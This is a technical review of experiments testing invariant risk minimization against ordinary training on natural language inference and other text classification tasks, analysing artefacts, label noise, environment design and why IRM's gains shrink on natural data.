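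Unequal class proportions, such as those in EIIL's environments for MultiNLI, also make a stable feature look unstable. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the log-odds of the label given the stable features are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The first term is the same in every environment as long as the stable features keep their relation to the label, but the second depends on the share $\eta$ of examples with label 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping $\eta$ fixed.

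Researchers can weight the training pairs so that each environment has the same label proportions, as Chen and colleagues did. This may be necessary even for SNLI, because some labels have stronger clues than others and sorting the pairs by artefact can upset the label balance. Balancing the training environments does not help when the proportions change at test time. Entailments make up a third of the pairs in balanced three-label data but half of HANS, so even a model that used only stable features would be fitted to the wrong proportion of entailments. If the new proportions are known, one can correct the logits without retraining the representation.

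## What happened when IRM was tested on NLI

Dranker and colleagues compared IRM with ERM in three settings, each closer to real NLI data than the last. They began with an artificial task and an artificial artefact, then added an artificial artefact to SNLI, and finally used the artefacts that crowd workers had left in SNLI and MultiNLI. On test pairs where the artefact pointed to the wrong label, IRM beat ERM in all three settings. But its lead shrank from 100 percentage points in the artificial task to 2.5 or less with the natural artefacts.

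Every experiment had two training environments of equal size. ERM trained on the two combined, while IRM used the IRMv1 penalty. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the model was the smaller version of BERT. ERM made four passes through the training data, and IRM made one warm-up pass with $\lambda = 1$ followed by four passes with $\lambda = 10{,}000$. Training stopped early if the validation loss stopped falling. The validation data had the same mix of aligned and misaligned pairs as the training data, so model selection did not depend on the test environments, whereas in the original Colored MNIST experiment it did. Results are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations after the ±.

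### A toy version of the task

In the artificial task, the premise and hypothesis are each a single letter, a or b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. Neither letter predicts the label by itself. Dranker and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, then added a second letter to each hypothesis, usually c for non-entailment and d for entailment. The added letter matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They flipped no labels in the test data, where the added letter was always wrong.

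| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.3% | 0% |
| IRM | 75.4% | 100% |

The percentages match those in the earlier two-feature example, where ERM used both features but followed the artefact whenever the two disagreed. The features always disagree in this test set, so ERM could score 0% even if it also used the comparison of the letters. IRM can exceed 75% on the test data because the test labels contain no errors.

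Dranker and colleagues also tracked predictions during training for pairs that differed only in the added letter. These predictions stayed far apart under ERM but moved closer together under IRM once $\lambda$ became large, so the penalty worked as intended.

The flipped labels were necessary for this result. Without them, comparing the letters would have given the right answer on every training pair, and ERM would have gained little from using a letter that predicted the label only 85% of the time. The experiment was also easy in other ways, with 20,000 examples and a network with only ten units per layer.

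### Artificial markers in SNLI

The second experiment follows a design from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019). Dranker and colleagues placed one of three markers, each standing for one label, in front of every hypothesis in SNLI. The marker matched the pair's label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Otherwise it was one of the two wrong markers, chosen at random. Together, the two environments contained all of SNLI's roughly 549,000 training pairs. A reference model trained on SNLI without markers shows what a model would score if it had learned nothing from the markers.

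| Share of test pairs with the right marker | ERM | IRM | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% ± 0.3 | 92.3% ± 0.3 | 90.0% ± 0.3 |
| 33% | 85.2% ± 0.9 | 87.2% ± 0.5 | 89.3% ± 0.3 |
| 0% | 79.2% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 0.7 | 88.9% ± 0.6 |

When every marker is wrong, ERM scores 9.8 points below the reference and IRM scores 5.4 points below it, so IRM recovers a little less than half of the accuracy that ERM loses. In the first row, where the markers are as reliable as in training, IRM scores 2.4 points above the reference, so it almost certainly still uses the markers.

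ERM is far more accurate here than in the toy task because BERT can predict the label more reliably from the sentences than from the markers. The reference model is right about 90% of the time without markers, while the markers match the label on 80% of the pooled training pairs. Each of the two wrong markers appears 10% of the time, so seeing a marker multiplies the odds of its label against either alternative by eight. Roughly, then, a model that combined both sources would still choose the right label whenever the sentences alone made it more than eight times as likely as the marker's label. The markers would cause errors only on the less certain pairs, and ERM's loss of 9.8 points would mean that about a tenth of the pairs are of this kind.

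The result does not depend on the particular markers. Dranker and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sets of ordinary words that never occur in SNLI, such as "walters", "obligatory" and "rebecca". When all the markers were wrong, ERM scored 78% to 79% and IRM 83% to 84%.

Dranker and colleagues also gave every test pair the same marker, whatever its label. ERM scored 85.4% with the contradiction marker, 86.0% with the entailment marker and 84.3% with the neutral one. They suggest that the neutral score is lowest because neutral pairs are harder to recognise from the text, so the model learns to depend more on their marker. The differences are small given standard deviations of about one point, so this is weak evidence. IRM scored between 86.6% and 87.8% in the same test.

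### Natural artefacts

For the natural artefacts, Dranker and colleagues built environments from the sorted pairs, with artefact strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. They tested the trained models separately on artefact-free, aligned and misaligned pairs.

The experiment on hypothesis artefacts used SNLI, and the one on overlap artefacts used MultiNLI. Dranker and colleagues tested on MultiNLI's mismatched development set because the official test labels are not public. Overlap does not help to distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions, so they merged these two labels. This made the labels unequal in size, so they weighted the loss by label and reported macro F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores.

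| Artefact and measure | Method | Artefact-free | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, accuracy | ERM | 84.5% ± 0.6 | 97.4% ± 0.3 | 62.6% ± 1.2 |
| Hypothesis, accuracy | IRM | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 2.9 | 65.1% ± 2.3 |
| Overlap, macro F1 | ERM | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 2.0 |
| Overlap, macro F1 | IRM | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

For hypothesis artefacts, IRM is 2.5 points more accurate than ERM on the misaligned pairs and 6.0 points less accurate on the aligned ones. Whether this is a net improvement depends on how often the artefact points to the right label in the data the model is used on. If the artefact became uninformative, it would point to the right label on a third of the pairs that carry it. Assuming the accuracies in the table still hold, ERM would then be right on 74.2% of these pairs and IRM on 73.9%. IRM is more accurate on these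 pairs only if the artefact points to the right label on fewer than about 29% of them. It is also 1.8 points less accurate than ERM on the pairs without the artefact.

A defender of IRM can argue that the out-of-distribution goal is accuracy in the worst environment, not average accuracy. By that standard IRM is better than ERM, because it is more accurate on the misaligned pairs, which are the worst case. But IRM is still 26 points less accurate on the misaligned pairs than on the aligned ones. The gap for ERM is 35 points, and IRM's is smaller mostly because IRM is less accurate on the aligned pairs.

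The small gain for overlap artefacts combines opposite changes on the two labels. Among the misaligned pairs, the entailments have little word overlap and the non-entailments have a lot. IRM raised accuracy on the entailments from 49.0% to 59.7%, although the standard deviation for IRM was 15.8 points, and lowered accuracy on the non-entailments from 80.7% to 77.8%. The model thus became somewhat less likely to reject an entailment because the sentences share few words, but slightly more likely to wrongly predict entailment because they share many.

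### HANS and revised premises

The loss on high-overlap non-entailments is a bad sign for HANS, whose difficult half consists of such pairs. Dranker and colleagues tested the models from the overlap experiment on it, with these accuracies:

| Correct label | Method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment | ERM | 0.41% | 1.24% | 5.79% |
| Non-entailment | IRM | 0.18% | 0.51% | 1.76% |
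| Entailment | ERM | 99.5% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Entailment | IRM | 99.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

Models trained with either method predict "entailment" almost every time. Since the two labels are equally common, overall accuracy is 50.8% for ERM and 50.3% for IRM. Even ERM does worse on the non-entailments than the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues trained on all of MultiNLI. Dranker and colleagues say the two results are not comparable because they used less training data, their environments made the artefact stronger, and they merged two of the labels before training.

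They attribute the lack of improvement to HANS containing different artefacts from the ones that varied between their environments, and say that IRM does not extend to artefacts of another type. MultiNLI suggests a more specific reason. A model can label about half of the training pairs that contradict the overlap rule by noticing that a negation in the premise is missing from the hypothesis, which does not help on HANS. The training data contain very few examples of the constructions that would help, and changing the mix of existing pairs cannot add new ones.

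But a training method can improve results on HANS without new training sentences. He, Zha and Wang trained the main model to learn what an artefact-only model leaves unexplained, which improved performance on HANS's non-entailments with little loss on its entailments. The improvement was largest when the artefact-only model used hand-designed overlap features and smaller when it was given only the hypothesis. Like Dranker and colleagues' experiments, theirs suggest that correction works best for the artefact it targets. Their results also suggest that MultiNLI is probably not the only reason IRM failed, although differences in the amount of data and in the labels prevent a direct comparison.

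The models from the experiment on hypothesis artefacts were also tested on Revised Premises, a set of SNLI pairs in which people rewrote the premise to change the label but left the hypothesis as it was. A clue in the hypothesis that matched the old label therefore misleads the model. ERM scored 58.6% ± 1.0 and IRM 59.2% ± 2.2, which is no clear difference. A large difference was unlikely anyway, because IRM gained only 2.5 points on SNLI's own misaligned pairs and some of the revised pairs will lack a strong clue. The result is therefore consistent with IRM having a small benefit or none.

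### Why the gains shrink

In the toy task, the artefact predicted the label better than the stable feature did, so ERM relied on it completely and IRM had a lot to correct. With real sentences, what BERT captures of the pair's meaning is usually the better predictor. Dranker and colleagues conclude that this makes ERM less likely to rely heavily on the artefact, while IRM fails to discard it completely. The two methods therefore perform similarly.

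Pretraining probably narrows the difference further. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) found that BERT with ordinary training scored only about 4 points below the upper bound used in that comparison on MultiNLI's hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Even a very good correction for hypothesis artefacts might therefore add only a few points. BERT was much more vulnerable on HANS, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain IRM's failure there.

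Why IRM keeps part of the artefact is less clear. Dranker and colleagues did not test the possible causes, but the theoretical work suggests two. Errors in confidence may cancel out in the penalty, which can happen when the stable feature is very reliable. BERT's 90% accuracy on SNLI without markers is close to the threshold for this, which is about 92% with two labels. Alternatively, BERT may fit the training pairs so well that the penalty has almost no effect.

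### Noisier labels on the misaligned pairs

Some of the misaligned pairs are hard for people too. SNLI's test pairs have labels from five annotators, and Dranker and colleagues counted how many of the five agreed with the majority:

| Test pairs | Three of five | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact-free | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| Aligned | 11% | 28% | 60% |
| Misaligned | 31% | 32% | 38% |

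They infer that the stable features are noisier in the misaligned pairs and that the best achievable accuracy is lower there. The counts can be used to estimate roughly how much lower. A randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority on 60%, 80% or 100% of the pairs in the three columns, which averages to about 90% for aligned pairs, 86% for artefact-free pairs and 81% for misaligned pairs. These figures slightly overstate a new annotator's agreement, since each annotator helped to form the majority. Human agreement falls by about 9 points between aligned and misaligned pairs, while ERM's accuracy falls by 35. The difficulty of the pairs explains some of BERT's errors on the misaligned set, but probably not most of them.

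The same counts give a rough estimate of how much label quality differs between the training environments. Dranker and colleagues report agreement only for the test set, so the estimate assumes that the training pairs are similar. The expected agreement is then about 87% in the environment where the artefact's strength is 0.7 and about 89% where it is 0.9.

With a penalty weight of 10,000, even a difference as small as two points matters. In the earlier case of two labels and a single feature, if the feature is right on 87% of the pairs in one environment and 89% in the other, the best logit on the pooled data is about 2.0. This makes the model one point overconfident in the first environment and one point underconfident in the second. The squared slopes add up to about 0.0008, which gives a penalty of about 8. Using the feature lowers the total loss of the two environments by only about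 0.65 compared with a model that outputs zero for every pair, so the useless model has a better IRMv1 objective value.

Most of Dranker and colleagues' runs did not end at the useless solution. A network that has learned many features and fitted most of the pairs has a smaller penalty than this one-feature model, and gradient descent may not reach the useless solution from where the warm-up leaves the network. Still, the calculation shows how little label noise is needed to make that solution attractive when $\lambda$ is this large.

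### Prevalence, strength and the amount of data

Dranker and colleagues next varied the artefact's prevalence, its strength and the amount of data, one at a time, and measured accuracy on misaligned test pairs. For natural artefacts, they could hold the other two factors fixed only by using much smaller training sets than in the main experiments. The table shows the approximate number of training pairs in each case and the range of the varied factor.

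| Factor varied | Markers in SNLI | Hypothesis artefacts | Overlap artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 549,000 pairs; 0.1 to 1.0 | 134,000 pairs; 0.6 to 1.0 | 87,000 pairs; 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Strength | 549,000 pairs; from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 1.0 | 152,000 pairs; same range | 145,000 pairs; same range |
| Amount of data | 25,000 to 500,000 pairs | 25,000 to 250,000 pairs | 25,000 to 150,000 pairs |

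As prevalence rose, IRM became more accurate on the misaligned pairs. With markers in SNLI, it outperformed ERM only when most pairs carried one. With the natural artefacts, several IRM runs failed completely, but the others outperformed ERM. Dranker and colleagues suggest that every additional pair with the artefact provides more evidence of its instability when the penalty is computed. This fits the earlier calculation of how prevalence affects the penalty in the two-feature example.

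Stronger spurious correlations harmed ERM more than IRM. With markers in SNLI, ERM's accuracy fell as the markers became more reliable in training, while IRM's stayed roughly the same. With the natural artefacts, both methods lost accuracy, but IRM lost less. Most IRM runs did clearly better than ERM, although some again performed very poorly.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) reports a similar effect when an artificial artefact in MultiNLI was made stronger. As the proportion of training examples that followed the artefact rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 61.7% on test pairs where the artefact was misleading. Accuracy on the original test data only fell from 84.1% to 83.6%, so the problem would have been almost undetectable with an ordinary test set.

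The artefact's strength always differed by 20 points between the two training environments, but this gap was easier for IRM to detect when the artefact was stronger. The IRM penalty responds to the difference between the environments' best logits, which grows with strength. With three labels and errors split evenly between the two wrong ones, the best logits favour the artefact's label by 0.69 at a strength of 0.5, 1.54 at 0.7 and 2.89 at 0.9. The difference is therefore 0.85 between strengths of 0.5 and 0.7, but 1.35 between 0.7 and 0.9. Strengthening the artefact thus makes ERM more likely to rely on it, but also makes its instability easier to detect with IRM.

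The effect of training set size depended on the artefact. With markers in SNLI, IRM equalled or beat ERM at every size, though its results varied more with small training sets. Its lead seemed to narrow as the data grew, perhaps because the markers are simple and BERT learns the real task better with more examples. For natural artefacts, ERM was better when data was scarce. IRM beat it at several of the larger sizes for hypothesis artefacts, but only at the largest size for overlap artefacts. The artefact-only model for overlap was less accurate and less confident, which may have made the environments worse.

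More data reduces sampling error, which IRM can treat as a real difference between environments. It also lengthens the warm-up, which Dranker and colleagues do not discuss. They processed 512 pairs at a time, so a warm-up of one pass takes about 1,070 updates with the full SNLI training set, 260 with 134,000 pairs and only 49 with 25,000. After 49 updates, BERT may have learned too little about the task for the penalty to select among its features. A longer warm-up for the smaller sets would show how much of IRM's weakness comes from the small amount of data itself.

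### Unstable training and collapsed runs

IRM's results varied more from seed to seed than ERM's in nearly all the tests with natural artefacts. On aligned SNLI pairs, for example, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for IRM and 0.3 for ERM. This makes it uncertain whether the smaller gains are real. The following standard errors come from the reported standard deviations, treating the five runs of each method as independent:

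| Test | IRM's gain over ERM | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all markers wrong | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| SNLI, misaligned by hypothesis artefacts | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| MultiNLI, misaligned by overlap artefacts | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Revised Premises | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Only the gain with the artificial markers is beyond reasonable doubt. The gain for hypothesis artefacts is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with five runs per method. The other two gains could easily be due to chance.

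IRM failed more seriously in the experiments that varied the prevalence and strength of the natural artefacts. Some runs ended with accuracy close to chance on the training, validation and test data. Dranker and colleagues describe this as a collapse to a null representation, which keeps no useful information about the pair. The ordinary part of the IRMv1 loss is supposed to prevent this, but the calculation with 87% and 89% shows how the penalty can outweigh that part when $\lambda$ is very large. Dranker and colleagues say that adjusting $\lambda$ to avoid the problem is an open issue.

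A collapsed run is easy to recognise because it also fails on the training data, so researchers can discard it and train again without needing any examples from the test environment. Dranker and colleagues kept these runs in their results for completeness and showed the five seeds separately. IRM's successful runs usually beat ERM when the artefact was common and strong, but a user who trained only once could have ended up with a useless model.

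The collapses also make it harder to separate the factors. They occurred in experiments with 87,000 to 152,000 pairs, whereas the main experiments had at least 245,000. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the smaller size caused them. If so, the experiments on natural artefacts measured how prevalence and strength affect IRM when it has too little data, and the effects might be smoother with more data.

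### Later tests on NLI

Dranker and colleagues' experiments on real NLI data used one model, two environments at a time and a single pair of values for the penalty weight $\lambda$, so they cannot show how IRM would perform with a stronger language model, many environments or a carefully chosen $\lambda$. Two later comparisons changed some of these conditions and reached different results.

Huang and colleagues separated the aligned pairs from the misaligned ones and divided the artefact-free pairs so that the artefact was equally common in both environments. IRM was 4.3 points more accurate than ERM on misaligned test pairs and 2.4 points less accurate on aligned ones. Given these figures, IRM is more accurate than ERM on pairs that carry the artefact whenever the artefact points to the correct label for fewer than about 64% of them. In Dranker and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding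 limit was about 29%.

The sharper contrast between the environments, with artefact strengths of 100% and 0%, is a plausible reason for the better result. The result also suggests that IRM can help even when label noise differs between environments. If the training labels are like those in the test set, expected annotator agreement differs by about 7 points between Huang and colleagues' two environments, yet IRM improved accuracy on the misaligned pairs.

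However, part of their gain may come from how IRM weights examples rather than from invariance. IRM's objective adds up the average loss of each environment, so both environments count equally regardless of size. Dranker and colleagues' environments were the same size, but in Huang and colleagues' data the environment with the misaligned pairs held only about a fifth of the examples. If the training code followed the formula, IRM gave each misaligned pair about four times as much weight as each aligned one. This extra weight can by itself reduce reliance on an artefact. Running ERM with the same weights would show how much the penalty added.

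Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including MultiNLI. They divided its pairs into six groups by label and by whether the text contained a negation, then compared accuracy on the worst group. They used BERT and about 206,000 training pairs. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one with three seeds. IRM's settings included a penalty weight between 0.1 and 100,000 and a warm-up of up to 10,000 steps. These are the results when every method could use the group labels:

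| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.9% ± 0.1 | 66.8% ± 0.5 | 8.1% ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 77.8% ± 0.6 | 63.6% ± 1.3 | 11.2% ± 1.8 |
| GroupDRO | 81.1% ± 0.3 | 76.0% ± 0.7 | 9.8% ± 1.0 |

IRM did worse than ERM on both measures of accuracy. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Yang and colleagues selected the models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, which real users could not do. It was also possible to improve on ERM with this data, since GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points over ERM.

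The last column shows calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. IRM had the highest error of the three, although one might have expected it to be well calibrated because the IRMv1 penalty acts on a model's confidence. Evidently, either the penalty did not achieve good calibration in each training environment, or that calibration did not carry over to the test data.

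These results probably differ from Dranker and colleagues' in large part because the artefact is rarer. By Yang and colleagues' measure of imbalance, only about 7% of MultiNLI's pairs contain a negation, whereas at least 60% of the pairs carried the artefact in the SNLI and MultiNLI experiments that varied prevalence for natural artefacts. Low prevalence was one of the conditions in which IRM was weak in those experiments. Sampling error is also a problem, because the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 training pairs, 0.7% of the total.

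The choice of environments may have added to the difficulty. The obvious way to use Yang and colleagues' annotation is to put pairs with a negation in one environment and pairs without in the other. Every pair within an environment then has the same value of the feature, so this grouping does not vary the artefact's strength. The environments would also have different label proportions, since contradictions are more common among pairs with a negation. This difference alone can make a sound comparison of premise and hypothesis look unstable. If Yang and colleagues formed IRM's environments in this way, their result is better evidence about that grouping than about how IRM would perform with environments designed to vary the artefact's strength.

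## Tests on other text tasks and on large benchmarks

IRM's gains on NLI ranged from very large in an artificial version of the task to slight with natural artefacts. Results on other text tasks vary almost as widely, and Grunenwald and colleagues report some of the largest gains on real text.

### Three ways a spurious correlation can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues wanted to know whether IRM's success depends on how a feature comes to predict the label. They compared three mechanisms:

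| Mechanism | Source of the correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | The label produces the feature | A film's genre determines whether "pine" or "ash" appears in its description |
| Confounding | A hidden variable influences both the label and the feature | The hidden variable biases the label and also determines the inserted word |
| Selection | The dataset favours certain combinations | Most of the romances have long descriptions and most of the thrillers short ones |

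A negation word that an SNLI worker writes to make a hypothesis false is a label-generated feature.

For the first mechanism, they inserted a word throughout each text, before common words such as "the" and "of". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. For confounding, the inserted word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and always in the test data. For selection, they did not change the texts but chose which ones to include, so that 70% of the examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test data were aligned.

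The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film description was for a thriller or a romance. Each dataset had between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. A frozen DistilBERT model turned each text into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier was trained on those numbers. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test data, with ERM first and IRM second.

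| Mechanism | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM is more accurate on the reversed data in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. It still uses the artefact to some extent. With label-generated words in book reviews, its accuracy falls from 75.8% on data like the training data to 67.2% on the reversed data, whereas a model that ignored the inserted words should be about equally accurate on both.

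IRM tended to be more accurate on the reversed data when the training environments differed more in artefact strength. When they did not differ, IRM did no better than ERM.

The results for confounding are less certain than the others. When Grunenwald and colleagues searched for a good penalty weight, they recorded test accuracy for four values of $\lambda$ and four rates of label noise on each dataset. They write that IRM consistently outperformed ERM in this search, but ERM is ahead in every confounding comparison in their table. On news topics with a fifth of the labels flipped, for example, ERM reaches 81.4% and IRM with $\lambda = 100$ reaches 77.0%. They averaged the search results over two artefact strengths, which may account for part of the conflict with the main results, but they do not explain the conflict.

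### Why these conditions favour IRM

The main experiments with label-generated words flipped 20% of the training labels to keep the real content of the text from dominating. Content that predicts the true label of 67% of book reviews agrees with only about 60% of the labels after such flipping, whereas the inserted word agrees with 80%. ERM therefore has a strong reason to follow the word. The penalty search shows how much the flipping matters. These are accuracies on reversed data with label-generated words and $\lambda = 100$:

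| Training labels flipped | Book reviews, ERM → IRM | News topics, ERM → IRM | Film genres, ERM → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% → 67.6% | 80.7% → 73.3% | 51.6% → 68.5% |
| 10% | 24.8% → 67.1% | 64.5% → 78.2% | 35.0% → 71.6% |
| 20% | 11.2% → 67.2% | 41.0% → 80.2% | 14.9% → 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1% → 67.2% | 30.9% → 80.5% | 7.5% → 73.8% |

Most of the change comes from ERM getting worse. With clean labels, IRM's lead on book reviews and film genres is less than half as large as with 20% of labels flipped, and IRM trails ERM by 7 points on news topics. News topics are probably the closest to NLI in this respect, because the text itself predicts the label well.

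The frozen encoder also helps IRM. A two-label classifier on top of it has 768 weights, too few to memorise tens of thousands of examples, so the penalty cannot vanish as it can when a large network fits all its training data. Freezing also makes ERM look worse, because fine-tuning would let the encoder extract more from the content of the text, and ERM would then gain less from the artefact. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the encoder to compare the two objectives on identical features, and they name full fine-tuning as future work.

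Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments around a known artefact and then reversed it completely, so their test measured IRM's benefit on misleading examples but not its cost on the rest. Both conditions also favour IRM, but both were present in the NLI experiments, where Dranker and colleagues found only small gains with natural artefacts. Reversal and well-designed environments are therefore not enough to produce a large gain.

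That earlier study built its environments from artefact strength, but Grunenwald and colleagues say that it treated MultiNLI's genres as environments and found limited benefits. The mistake matters because it suggests that poorly chosen environments caused the weak NLI results.

### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested artefacts that already have a meaning for the model. They used Bias in Bios, a set of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender, and trained the model to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. The model did not receive gender as an input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

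Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. For the five pairs with the most similar biographies, it rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, and for five very dissimilar pairs, it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. Biographies from similar professions differ less in other ways, so ERM relies more on gender. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

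This experiment also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because a profession's vocabulary is otherwise such a strong clue. In a separate run with six professions, where the content was more informative, ERM reached 70.6% on reversed data, compared with about 17% for guessing. That run used one random seed, and Grunenwald and colleagues report no IRM result for it.

The second dataset, ActorCorr, consists of film reviews in which software replaced the name of an actor. In 5% of the training reviews, "Morgan Freeman" was paired with favourable verdicts and "Adam Sandler" with unfavourable ones. This pairing always held in one environment and held 85% of the time in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues tested three versions of each review, which were the original, one with the name that matched its verdict, and one with the name that did not.

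| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

With $\lambda = 100$, IRM relies much less on the name but is less accurate overall. With $\lambda = 10$, it scores 74.5% on the three versions together, 0.6 points above ERM, but this difference is too small to be reliable with three seeds and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.7.

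The larger penalty also affected favourable and unfavourable reviews differently. Inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy on unfavourable reviews by 14.8 points but raised it on favourable ones by 5.1. The average loss is only 4.9 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM, but this understates the model's sensitivity to the names because the two effects partly cancel. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names had different associations in DistilBERT before training, so one penalty weight could not correct both equally.

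### Earlier tests on sentiment and toxic comments

The first test of IRM on text closely followed the design of Colored MNIST. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, took sentences from film reviews, flipped a quarter of the labels and ended each sentence with a new full stop or exclamation mark. Favourable sentences got a full stop and unfavourable ones an exclamation mark in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test examples. The model averaged pretrained word vectors and fed the result to a small network.

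ERM scored 30.4% on the reversed test data. IRM scored 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the added punctuation (61.5%). The test set had only about 290 sentences, too few to establish that IRM matches that model, but IRM's lead over ERM is far too large to be due to chance.

Choe and colleagues also varied the Colored MNIST task to find the limits of the method, and several of their results bear on NLI:

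- With more labels, IRM's advantage shrank. Test accuracy was 67.6% with two labels, 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while a model trained on images without colour stayed near 72%.
- With different amounts of label noise in the two environments, IRM coped at first. It scored 70.4% when the rates differed by 5 points. When they differed by 10 points, as much as the reliability of the colour did, accuracy was close to 50%, and beyond that IRM began to follow colour.
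- Without label noise, ERM scored 92.7% on the test data and IRM 91.0%, even though IRM trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. A model trained without colour scored 97.9%, so the colour was still harming both.

The last result agrees with the later one on news topics and with the small gains on natural NLI data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) repeated the punctuation experiment and found a similar pattern. With 25% of the labels flipped, IRMv1 came close to the best possible result. With clean labels, the paper's alternative algorithm was much more accurate than both IRMv1 and ERM. IRMv1's weakness with clean labels may therefore come partly from its penalty rather than from the idea of invariance.

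Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tried a harder task without flipping any labels. They classified online news comments as toxic or not. The artefact was the mention of a demographic group, which matched toxicity in 80% of the comments in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Like Grunenwald and colleagues, they trained a linear classifier on fixed sentence vectors.

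| Group mentioned | ERM, test | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with a mental illness or learning disability | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM gained 5 to 10 points for three groups and nothing for the fourth. Adragna and colleagues estimated that a perfectly invariant model could reach about 80%. They suggest the gains are smaller than with punctuation because a group is harder to recognise in the text, so ERM has to use other features too. When they added an explicit indicator of the group to the input, ERM's accuracy fell by about 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3.

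Adragna and colleagues then looked for the stable feature that IRM had used. The sum of a comment's word vectors grows with the comment's length, but the average does not. IRM scored 62.3% on the test data with sums and exactly 50% with averages. They conclude that IRM probably relied on comment length, which predicted toxicity equally well in both environments but does not make a comment toxic. A classifier that relies on length could fail on a site that limits comments to a few hundred characters. The evidence is indirect, since averaging also makes the inputs smaller, and a score of exactly 50% could mean that the penalty had driven the model to a useless solution.

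### Applying the idea to language models

*Invariant Language Modeling* applies invariance before a model learns any particular task. It continues training DistilBERT and RoBERTa to predict hidden words, using a different algorithm from IRMv1. Each environment has its own output layer, and the model averages the predictions of all these layers. Training alternates between environments, updating each one's output layer and the shared body of the model to reduce that environment's loss.

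One experiment used clean Wikipedia articles as the first environment and the full web pages, with their formatting code, as the second. The measure was perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between. DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.71 with ordinary training and 4.43 with invariant training, a small but consistent improvement.

Another experiment tried to remove gender stereotypes by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in part of the data. Ordinary training needs the swapped part to be about as large as the original part, but invariant training worked as well when it was only a tenth as large.

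The gains were less clear with natural environments. The model trained on 11 kinds of text, such as news and film subtitles, and was tested on new text of those kinds and on 9 unfamiliar kinds. For DistilBERT, perplexity fell by about 4% on the unfamiliar kinds, from 31.5 to 30.3, and by 22% on the familiar ones, from 26.0 to 20.3. If the method worked by discarding unstable features, it should have helped more on unfamiliar text. Some of the improvement probably came from combining several output layers, because a version that combined them without the turn-taking also lowered perplexity on familiar text, to 22.3. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose only from 72.1 to 72.5. *Invariant Language Modeling* attributes this to environments that did not suit those tasks and leaves open how to choose better ones.

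### Natural shifts and well-tuned baselines

Tests on text from different sources, which seem to provide ready-made environments, have not shown a clear benefit from IRM. WILDS, a benchmark published in 2021, collects datasets whose distributions shift for natural reasons, such as a change of source or a different mix of subgroups. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, including on text. As with MultiNLI's genres, the artefacts may vary too little between such sources.

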